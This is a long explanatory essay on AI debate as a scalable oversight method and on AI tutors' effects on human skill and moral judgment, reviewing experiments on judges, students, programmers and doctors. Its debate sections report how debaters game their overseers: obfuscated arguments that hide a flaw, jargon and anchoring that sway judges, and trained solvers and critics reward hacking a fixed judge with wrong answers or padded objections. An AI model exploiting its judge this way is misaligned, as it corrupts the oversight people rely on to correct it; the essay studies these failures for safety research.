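A debate can be short even when the full argument is very large. Suppose an answer rests on ten supporting claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has a million claims, and self-consultation would need a copy to check each one. In a debate, Bob picks whichever of Alice's ten claims he thinks is false. Alice defends it with ten more, Bob picks again, and after six steps they reach a single claim that the judge can check. If the judge finds it true, this counts in favor of Alice's whole argument, because Bob would have attacked a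 weaker point if he had known of one.

Irving and colleagues make this precise with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. H alone can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI system proposes an answer x and H checks it, the method covers the class NP, the questions for which some x makes H(q, x) true. If a second system may object with y, the first system wins when there is an x such that H(q, x, y) is true for every y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount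 of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that this class is much larger than NP.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Alice says how many primes there are below about a million and how many of those lie in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong too, so Bob names that half and she splits it again. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime.

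Irving and colleagues devised debate while trying to understand amplification, a training method in which a person answers questions by putting sub-questions to an AI system. Amplification resembles self-consultation, and their analogy places it in PSPACE, like debate, because recursion to a polynomial depth can solve the same problems as a game of polynomial length. But self-consultation requires a person to think of the right sub-questions, whereas in debate an opponent trying to win can look for them.

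The result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may carry out a simple check wrongly. Many arguments also depend on weighing evidence, which is harder to split into separately checkable parts than a count of primes.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the million-claim tree, Bob knew which of Alice's claims was false. But Alice could split an easy question into claims so hard that neither of them can tell which one is false, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose she gives 100 claims, exactly one of which is false. Bob is sure that her conclusion is wrong, but he can only guess which claim to attack, so 99 times out of 100 he will attack a true one and lose. The problem has also arisen in practice, in earlier experiments reported by Barnes in 2020.

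The original theory avoided the problem by letting debaters compute without limit. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, so the debate no longer saves work by following only one path through the tree.

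*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her answer into claims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each claim a probability. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Bob only has to give probabilities that Alice cannot show to be wrong, so he no longer has to find the flaw. In the example, he might give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99 percent. Alice does not know which claim is false either, so she has no reliable way to improve on his probabilities.

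This protection also defeats some honest arguments. If Alice's conclusion needs all 100 claims, and they are independent, then lowering each from 100 to 99 percent lowers the chance that all are true to about 37 percent. An honest Alice with such an argument could lose, because the judge cannot distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover to find a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the claims make little difference to the conclusion. Given that, she can win against any dishonest estimator. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even without stability, using a comparable amount of computation. (An earlier version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the authors found and corrected.)

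A bias toward stable arguments might suit a deliberator well. Moral arguments that reach a startling conclusion through a long chain of plausible steps are often unstable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise claims. But some unstable arguments are correct, and a deliberator who relied on this protocol could never accept them unless someone found a more stable argument for the same conclusion.

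### What human judges did

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes early experiments in which judges of short debates about reading passages often did no better than they did with simple baselines. Later researchers let the debaters read a text that was hidden from the judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that, in this setup, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that the judges did better still when the researchers had made the debaters more persuasive. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that without the hidden text, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. This is discouraging for deliberators, because AI systems debating ethics would have no hidden text to quote.

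Two later studies recorded what people believed beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. Each judged several claims as true or false, before and after questioning either two opposed AI debaters or one AI "consultant". The consultant argued for an assigned answer, which was equally likely to be right or wrong. Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about developments, most of them unfamiliar to the public, such as supersonic aircraft. Each person saw only one debate or one consultation, and about half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

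| Topic | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | One consultant | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Technology | One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate did better than the consultant both times. In the COVID-19 study, when a consultant argued for the wrong answer to people who started with the right one, about half of them switched. People with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 8.6 percent of debates and 22.9 percent of consultations. Skeptics also became more accurate after debates (from 62 to 69 percent), but the consultant helped them too, and the difference between the two methods could have been due to chance.

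The gains are modest. Guessing would have given 50 percent in the technology study, so 57.6 percent is a weak result, and the improvement looks large partly because the judges began below chance. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people talk to each other after the debate added nothing. Language models serving as judges showed no consistent gain from debate, which matters for any proposal to replace the deliberator with a prediction of the deliberator.

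Presentation can also sway a judge who hears both sides. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Both debaters had the same evidence, but in most debates one of them also used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early anchoring claim to exploit a bias in the judge. On average these techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, so moving a technique from one side to the other changed a side's chance of winning by about 17 points. The study included only debates in which the technique had already swayed at least one AI judge, so 8.6 points may overstate the effect of a typical use of jargon. The data were too sparse to establish an effect for any one technique.

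Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first, but only 41 percent when it spoke second. They seem to have underweighted evidence against their first impression. However, the truthful side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so differences in how hard the stories were may explain some of the gap.

The 30 percent of judges who correctly identified which side had used a technique were less likely to choose that side. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that checklists might direct judges to such evidence, though the judges who mentioned it may have just been better at solving detective stories.

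### Whether the judge stays fixed

Irving and colleagues tested debate on handwritten digits, with an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture as the judge. It identified 59.4 percent of digits from random pixels, but when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, it chose the honest program's answer 88.9 percent of the time. This judge was fixed, because the researchers trained it beforehand and never changed it.

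Debaters can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a judge that stays the same throughout training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI model to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, with a weaker model as an unchanging judge. When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and slightly raised the solver's best accuracy, from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. But in early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer stopped this but made its objections somewhat less clear. Kenton and colleagues think that such training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge by default unless someone restricts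 them. They could detect the exploitation because they had the correct answers to the problems.

Human listeners also respond to the number of claims an AI makes, so debaters trained on human verdicts might learn to make more of them. An opponent offers some protection, since each debater gains by exposing the other's tricks, but a debater gains much less from exposing a trick it also uses. If both sides have learned that judges like confident statistics, neither has much reason to warn the judge about them. A long series of such debates might teach the judge to expect statistics in every good argument, even if each debate looked fair.

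Human judges also learn from debates, and Irving and colleagues count on this to some extent, suggesting that people could become better judges through training or practice. They designed debate mainly to produce verdicts for training AI systems, so they had less reason to care what a judge would believe a year later. A deliberator has to go on judging, and what they learn from each debate will affect their later verdicts. Carro and colleagues tested a small part of this by asking some people, after a debate, about a related question that the debaters had not discussed. These judges were right 58.4 percent of the time, too close to chance to establish that the debate had helped. If people do carry over what they learn, this is helpful when the lesson is a true one about supersonic aircraft. A lesson about which kinds of moral argument to trust would affect many more judgments, and nobody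 could look up whether it was true.

Some debates can succeed only if the judge's standards change. Irving and colleagues observe that an argument may depend on a method the judge does not know. For example, a judge who has never learned to reason with probabilities cannot tell whether several weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong case, so a debater must first convince them that the method is sound. A judge who accepts the method will weigh evidence differently from then on, which is enhancement under the definition used for tutoring. If the judge refuses every such method, debate can settle only questions they could already have settled with enough patience and the right facts.

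This is harder to assess for moral questions, because all these experiments relied on an answer key. The researchers knew which COVID-19 claims were true, who had committed the crime and what the digits were. Irving and colleagues said that someone could believe debate works for pictures of cats and dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They asked whether people could be argued out of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. If no moral truth exists apart from the judge's own values, debate might still work well for showing judges what their values imply. But a debater who changed those values would also change the right answer, so no one could refute the debater's argument.

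Researchers can still run part of the detective-story experiment on moral questions. Liu and colleagues measured how far jargon and the other techniques moved verdicts by assigning the techniques sometimes to one side and sometimes to the other, which does not require knowing who was guilty. Researchers could use the same design to test whether judges' verdicts on the moral status of insects, for example, depend on which debater uses the technical vocabulary.

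## Tutors, practice and dependence

A debater may have to teach the judge a method of reasoning to win an argument, but a tutor teaches such methods for their own sake. Deliberators would probably want a lot of teaching, because people who expect to think about ethics for decades have reason to get better at weighing evidence and imagining lives unlike their own. An AI tutor could give each of them patient, individual lessons, but the same system could also do the thinking for them.

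These two kinds of help have opposite effects on skill. People acquire most skills by trying something, getting it wrong and working out why. Someone who delegates the task skips this practice, so a beginner never forms the skill and an expert may gradually lose it. Checking an aid's work takes much of the same skill as doing the work, so the person also becomes less able to spot the aid's mistakes. They may then delegate more, because their own attempts look worse and worse compared with the aid's.

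### Students who practiced with AI

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books, laptops or AI. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

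The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. One group had their textbook and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot built on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. Teachers also supplied it with the correct solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes.

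The average scores below are out of 100 and come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. For the two AI groups, each score is the first group's average plus the estimated effect of the AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| The same plus GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| The same plus GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

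GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores. Its safeguards prevented the harm, but the students apparently learned nothing extra from solving more practice problems correctly.

The students misjudged how the tools had affected their learning. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought it had helped them do significantly better on the exam. Deliberators may be just as unreliable at judging what a tutor has done for them.

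GPT Base might have harmed students' learning by teaching them wrong methods, since it made many mistakes, or by letting them copy its answers and skip the practice. When Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51 percent of the time. If wrong methods were the cause, students should have done worse on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base usually got wrong. There were only weak signs of this, so Bastani and colleagues think that students mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch". A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but students would be no less tempted to copy its answers.

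The exam came at the end of the same session, so the experiment did not measure whether the students caught up later. AI help can also improve how well people do without it. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, from human tutors or from neither. People who got ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those who got none, and about as much as those who got the tutors' hints. Microsoft, which sells AI systems to schools, reviewed the evidence in *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) and reported that general-purpose tools can harm critical thinking when students use them to avoid the struggle that learning a skill requires.

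GPT Tutor's safeguards would be hard to copy in a tutor for deliberators. The teachers could write out the correct solution to each problem because they knew it. Nobody could do this for an ethics tutor without first settling the questions the deliberator is supposed to be working on.

### Programmers who learned with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults who were already competent in a field and had to learn something new in it. The 52 programmers in the study had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution to both tasks on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

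The programmers with the AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.74). They were not significantly faster either, partly because some of them spent many minutes composing questions for the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without the assistant ran into more errors, typically three, compared with one for those who had it. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and fixing them meant learning what the quiz tested.

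Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
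| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked why the code worked may have learned more anyway. Still, the two people who averaged 86 percent and the four who averaged 39 percent began in almost the same way, by having the assistant write the code, and differed in what they asked afterward. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it in, so slowing people down may not help unless they spend the extra time thinking.

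Some of the programmers who had used the assistant said afterward that they had felt "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But people can find it hard to go without AI, even when they have agreed to. In the first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. Anyone testing how deliberators perform without their aids would have to make sure they were not still using them.

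### Experts who already had the skill

The students and programmers failed to learn something new. Deliberators could also lose abilities they already had, and the best-known evidence about this comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. As part of a trial, the centers used the AI on some days and not on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

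The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months afterward, on days when the AI was off, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The drop was 6 percentage points, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5.

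The comparison was not randomized, and the two periods differed. The most important difference is probably that the centers did more examinations in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795. Poland had suspended its national screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors might look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each examination took. The patients also differed slightly, though the decline remained after adjustment for age and sex. The two centers with the highest detection rates beforehand saw the largest drops, which could happen just because unusually good results tend not to last.

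On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is also below the 28.4 percent they had achieved before they had any AI. Lost skill alone does not easily explain this. In earlier trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials overstated the benefit because the doctors working without AI had already come to rely on it. But the figures would be much the same if differences in patients or workload had lowered detection throughout the second period, with or without AI.

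Other specialists reached different conclusions. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, saw several reasons for caution about blaming AI alone. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, found a "reassuring signal" that doctors who use AI systems learn from them in the long run.

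Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months seems a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget how to recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and felt less responsible when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such a system. Lost skill would need retraining, whereas attention might recover after a few weeks without AI. The detection rate can't be used to distinguish these explanations because either would lower it.

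### The shortage of long studies

Several works from 2026 discuss how little is known about AI's effects over longer periods. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled experiments can measure whether people are learning, but only on a small scale. AI companies have records of what enormous numbers of users do with AI, but not of what those users could do without it. The paper therefore does not claim that AI is already eroding people's skills at scale.

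New results for students support the same conclusion as the Turkish experiment. According to FutureEd, an education policy outlet, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that was still awaiting peer review, adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pooled earlier studies, found no significant difference between short and long uses of AI in teaching. This is weak evidence that duration makes no difference, and it covers months of coursework at most, while deliberators might use a tutor for decades.

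*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) describes one of the few studies to follow people over time, in which Riedl and Bogert tracked how chess players used AI feedback. Some players improved and others stagnated, depending on how they engaged with the feedback. Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern within a single hour. But chess players find out whether they have improved by winning or losing games.

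### Losing a skill and losing the ability to notice error

Many people who own calculators could no longer multiply 1,237 by 456 on paper. Most of them could still tell that the answer cannot be 56,000, because 1,000 times 400 is already 400,000. They have lost a skill but can still notice when the calculator is wrong or they have pressed the wrong key. In other fields too, people can recognize faults in work they couldn't do better themselves. A good editor, for example, may see at once that a chapter fails without being able to write a better one.

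A deliberator can safely lose many skills if they can still notice errors. Losing the ability to tell a good argument from a bad one would be much worse, even if they could still construct arguments quickly.

The Turkish experiment suggests how people fare when they cannot spot an aid's mistakes. On practice problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, its users scored about 36 points higher than students who had only books and notes. The estimates imply that on problems where it always made logical errors, its users would have scored about 9 points lower than those students. They had the same books, so many of them must have trusted the chatbot over what they could have worked out themselves. Most of them had probably never been able to notice its errors, and the programmers, who were weak at finding faults, had also failed to learn the skill rather than lost it. Nobody has yet shown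 that AI makes people worse at noticing errors they used to notice, though the Polish doctors may be an example.

People may also not notice that their judgment has declined. De Jong cites a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance but made them overconfident about their own accuracy. A better aid could make this worse. Suppose an adviser gets 5 in every 100 answers wrong, and its user catches 4 of these errors and misses 1. Some years later the adviser gets only 2 in every 100 wrong, but the user is out of practice and catches only one error in five. The user now misses 1.6 errors per 100 answers, which is more than before, but sees only 0.4, and will naturally conclude that the adviser has become ten times more reliable.

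In mathematics or medicine, someone could eventually discover this by independently checking a sample of answers. On moral questions, often the only sign of an error is that the conclusion bothers the person who reached it. If years of good advice had dulled that reaction, no exam would reveal the loss.

### An adviser that applies your principles, and one that questions them

Philosophers have proposed both kinds of help for moral decisions. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu described an "artificial moral advisor". Users would tell it their principles and values, and it would gather the relevant facts and work out which option fits those principles best. It might recommend one meal to someone who wants to minimize animal suffering and a different one to someone who cares most about local farmers.

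Giubilini and Savulescu based their adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, whereas their adviser starts from the user's own values. They argued that this adviser would therefore respect people's autonomy, and even increase it, because many people fail to live by their principles out of ignorance or bias. The users who asked Claude whether they or their partner was in the wrong also wanted verdicts, but probably few began by stating the principles they wanted it to apply.

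In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected that such an adviser gives its users too passive a role. They proposed a Socratic assistant, which would mostly ask questions. If a user said that gene editing is wrong because it is unnatural, the assistant might ask what "unnatural" means, whether medicine is unnatural too, and whether the conclusion follows. It would also supply facts and alert users to their own limitations. Users would reach their own conclusions, and Lara and Deckers hoped that by doing so they would get better at moral reasoning.

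The artificial moral adviser could change its users' standards, even though it takes those standards as given and so looks like the more cautious choice for someone who fears being changed. Few people's principles are precise enough to produce verdicts. A user who says fairness matters more than loyalty has not said how much more, or what fairness requires when a sister needs a job. The adviser has to fill in such details, and users could gradually adopt its choices as their own. They would also get less practice at applying principles to cases, which is how people often find out a principle was wrong. They might not notice a slightly bad verdict, though they would probably still object to a monstrous one.

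A simpler problem for a deliberator is that the adviser needs to know which principles to apply, when a large part of what the deliberator is trying to decide is which principles to hold.

*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people discuss a public question and make recommendations. It uses Krakauer's distinction between complementary and competitive aids. A chatbot that guesses a participant's position from demographic data competes with that person's capacity for self-reflection, while prompts that ask people to state their own values, and point out tensions among them, exercise that capacity. Chwalisz and colleagues add that the same tool can strengthen a capacity in one setting and replace it in another.

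A Socratic assistant also has more influence than it may appear to, because it chooses the questions even if it never asserts anything. An assistant that regularly asked, "Would you say the same if the victim were a stranger?" would tend to make its users more impartial, while one that regularly asked what they owed their own parents would tend to make them less so. Either question is fair by itself, but after several hundred conversations, users might come to see the assistant's usual questions as the ones a thoughtful person asks.

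Professionals could also come to depend on being questioned. De Jong points out that people get used to repeated prompts and answer them without much thought, as they do with computer warnings. A professional who reflects only when the system tells them to may never form the habit of doing it alone, and would lose both the advice and the reflection if the system were taken away. De Jong asks whether an aid meant to preserve skill could itself cause deskilling. He also cites findings that requiring people to reason for themselves before accepting an AI's answer mostly benefits those who already enjoy thinking hard.

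### What Socratic questioning changed

*Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two preregistered experiments on AI-guided Socratic dialogue with about 5,000 participants. The AI prompted people to set out the arguments for their position on a contentious American political issue. The first experiment, on gun regulation related to mental health, compared this dialogue with writing down reflections, getting an AI's help with managing emotions, and having an AI correct grammar. The second, on abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification, compared it only with grammar correction.

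People with extreme positions became more moderate after Socratic dialogue. In the second experiment, they also gave more money across party lines and became less likely to endorse extreme comments. The effect was largest on abortion, where supporters of the two parties had agreed most at the start.

Analysis of the conversations suggested that the change came from people considering other points of view more. The quality of their arguments did not explain it. The dialogue had very little effect on issues it had not covered. When the researcher contacted participants again after a month, only some of the effects had lasted.

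If the dialogue had taught people to reason better, we would expect better arguments and at least some change in their views on other subjects. Participants seem to have changed their answers rather than learned a new skill. This should reassure anyone who fears that a single session of AI questioning could reshape a person's standards of judgment, but it gives little support to the idea that a Socratic assistant improves its users' moral reasoning. However, Lara and Deckers imagined continual use, and one conversation is a weak test of that.

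A more moderate position is not necessarily a more accurate one. Someone in 1800 who wanted to abolish slavery immediately held an extreme view, and a dialogue that made them more moderate would have done them no good. It is also a little worrying that the effect was concentrated among people who were initially unsure of their views or easily influenced by political elites. They may have had the most to learn, or just been the easiest to sway. Feeling in control also does not show that nothing was steering the participants. They felt as much in control with the Socratic AI as with the grammar checker, but people who wrote with slanted assistants rarely noticed the slant either.

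### The better the tutor, the plainer the enhancement

A good tutor, like an abacus, leaves people able to do alone what they once needed help to do. The aid that creates the least dependence is therefore also the clearest case of enhancement, and a deliberator who wants to stay both independent and unchanged may not be able to have both.

Suppose a deliberator needs an aid to follow a difficult argument, and later loses the aid. If they can still follow arguments of that kind, the aid has changed their abilities. If they cannot, they may have lost no ability they had before, so this is not dependence in the strict sense. But their conclusions from the argument now rest on an aid they can no longer check.

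The dilemma has exceptions. Fred needs no further help once he has looked inside the boxes, and looking has hardly changed him. Some answers are also hard to find but easy to check. A computer might take a long time to find the two large primes that multiply to a given number, but anyone with a pencil can check the answer by multiplying them. If moral arguments were like this, an AI could find them and an unchanged deliberator could verify them. Debate relies on much the same hope, which seems realistic for arguments based on an overlooked fact or a contradiction, but much less so for arguments meant to make people care about something new.

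People can also pass the removal test for different reasons, either because the aid made them better or because it made no lasting difference. The students who used GPT Tutor passed for the second reason, since they did as well on the exam as those who had used only books and notes. Someone who wanted an aid that neither changed them nor made them dependent could cite GPT Tutor, but once it was gone they would be no closer to an answer than if they had never used it.

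The tension is milder for some subjects than for others. A statistics tutor mostly adds to what a person can do, and the pupil can test much of what they learn against cases with known answers. A tutor in moral reasoning has to teach standards of judgment, namely which considerations count and how much weight to give them. The more such a tutor succeeded, the less sense it would make to call the pupil the same judge as before.

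### Education, writing and spectacles

One reply is that we already trust education, which is a kind of self-modification. Every adult got many of their standards from parents and teachers they did not choose, and we don't think this disqualifies them from making up their own minds. A deliberator who had never been to school would be a poor choice. If a human teacher may change how people judge, it seems arbitrary to forbid an AI tutor to do the same.

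The reply shows that we cannot reject an aid just because it changes someone's standards. But our trust in education varies a lot by subject. Many parents worry about who teaches their children religion or politics, but few worry about who teaches them long division, where wrong methods give wrong answers. We trust moral education as far as we do partly because no single teacher controls it. Children hear different things from their parents, their friends and teachers at several schools, and they often grow up to criticize all of them. A single AI system that tutored every deliberator would have far more influence than any human teacher, and nobody would have grown up under a rival tutor to disagree. Using several tutors with different training would make AI tutoring more like ordinary education, provided they did not all share the same faults.

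Another reply is that dependence is often harmless. People with poor eyesight cannot read road signs without their spectacles, and this does not make them worse judges of anything. But they know at once when their spectacles are missing or dirty, because the world looks blurred, and they can walk up to a sign to check that they read it correctly. Spectacles also do not influence which signs their wearers look at, whereas an adviser's job is to say what deserves attention.

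Writing is a more interesting comparison because it does affect how people think. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. The king was probably right, since few people today can recite a long poem, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get those memories back. Writing made up for the loss by making errors easier to notice, so people became better at checking arguments. A speech is gone once the speaker has finished, but readers can reread a written argument, compare it with what the author said earlier and show it to someone who disagrees.

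An AI adviser could have a similar effect if it gave people sources they could look up and arguments they could analyze. If it mostly gave verdicts, people would lose practice at reaching conclusions without getting any better at testing them.

Autopilots are perhaps a closer comparison than spectacles. According to Bastani and colleagues, overreliance on autopilots led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots use them as little as possible, so that they can still fly when the autopilot fails. Deliberators could likewise work through some questions without AI. But if their moral reasoning gets worse, they may find their conclusions as convincing as ever, whereas a rusty pilot will notice a rough landing.

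## Whether assistance brings the bootstrapping problem back

Practicing without AI can keep deliberators from depending on an aid, but it does not settle whether they should have accepted the aid in the first place. That decision may take judgment they do not yet have. If so, a deliberator choosing a tutor faces much the same problem as one choosing a brain implant.

1. Help strong enough to matter changes the deliberator's standards of judgment.
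2. Such a change is safe only if a competent judge approves it beforehand.
3. The deliberator is not yet a competent judge of such changes, and no one else is available.
4. Therefore, strong help faces the same problem as direct enhancement.

Ord hopes to make much of the progress with tools that don't change people's standards. Christiano trusts slow, familiar change, even if nobody competent approved it beforehand. Dai comes closest to accepting the whole argument, because he thinks most of the available help would leave the deliberators' worst flaws in place. Others would have AI systems replace humans as the judges of moral questions.

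### Narrow tools and deep flaws

In replies to Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord explained that he meant the long reflection to come before anyone builds superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. People could get help without the risk of building superintelligence by developing many narrower and safer tools, such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica. In the meantime, Ord would delay only radical steps, such as superintelligence or settling the galaxy, until people were sure that the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer version.

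Tools like these are a partial counterexample to the first premise. A deliberator might use a theorem prover to discover that five of their moral principles cannot all be true. The discovery would be important, and they could accept it by their existing standards, since they presumably already wanted to avoid contradicting themselves. But the program could not determine which of the five they should give up.

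A commenter on the same post used an analogy to distinguish help that people can check from help that changes them. Someone trying to find the prime factors of an enormous number has found only 2 and 7 after a century of work. A helper suggests a third factor, and a single division confirms it. The helper then hypnotizes the person, who comes away believing that the number is 2 × 2 and grateful for the information. Another commenter objected that a number has the same factors however anyone looks for them, whereas on some views of ethics the right answer is whatever a good process of reflection produces. If one of those views is correct, a deliberator has no check comparable to division.

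Dai doubts that narrow tools would be enough, because he thinks the main obstacle is a set of human flaws rather than ignorance, and that these flaws would be hard to fix even with AI help or greater intelligence. In his view, people have no workable moral framework, and much of their morality is a competition for status. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and they don't realize how bad they are. Flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments easily lead them astray. They also don't understand what philosophy is well enough to know how to fix these flaws. If Dai is right, an aid that leaves people's standards alone can't fix the flaws that matter most, and the first premise is true of any aid that could fix them.

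Dai's evidence for overconfidence includes FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and the early years of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. Dai thinks the people involved tried to do as much good as possible while taking their own philosophical and strategic competence for granted. A critic replied that FTX looked more like fraud and bad incentives, and that some people are much more competent than others. The critic thought our inability to coordinate on a large scale, which Dai had not listed, was a more urgent problem. Two organizations are weak evidence about humanity, though the history of philosophy contains plenty of other confident mistakes. Ord was sympathetic but was not sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement, since we have no better philosophers to compare ourselves with.

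Ord agreed with so much of *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he considered it part of the same project as the long reflection. He expects people to keep improving through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, as they have for about three thousand years, and doesn't expect narrow tools to remove the flaws. He would ideally give people thousands more years, and has calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future. People's standards would surely change a great deal in that time, and no competent judge would have approved most of the changes. Ord therefore has to reject the second premise even if the tools are modest.

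### Judging a change beforehand

For some changes, the second premise's demand may be impossible to meet, however wise the judge is. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what something is like, which they could not have known otherwise, and also changes their core preferences or goals. Her main example is having a first child. She also imagines an offer to become a vampire, which no human could evaluate from experience before accepting.

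The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains why this is a problem for the usual theory of rational choice. Suppose someone can bet $100 on a football team that has a 50 percent chance of winning, for a gain of $105 if it wins. The expected value is 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50, so the bet is worth taking. This calculation requires a value for each outcome. Someone deciding whether to become a parent may be unable to give parenthood a value, because that depends partly on what it is like, which they don't yet know. Even if they could, they might value sleep, work and money quite differently a year later.

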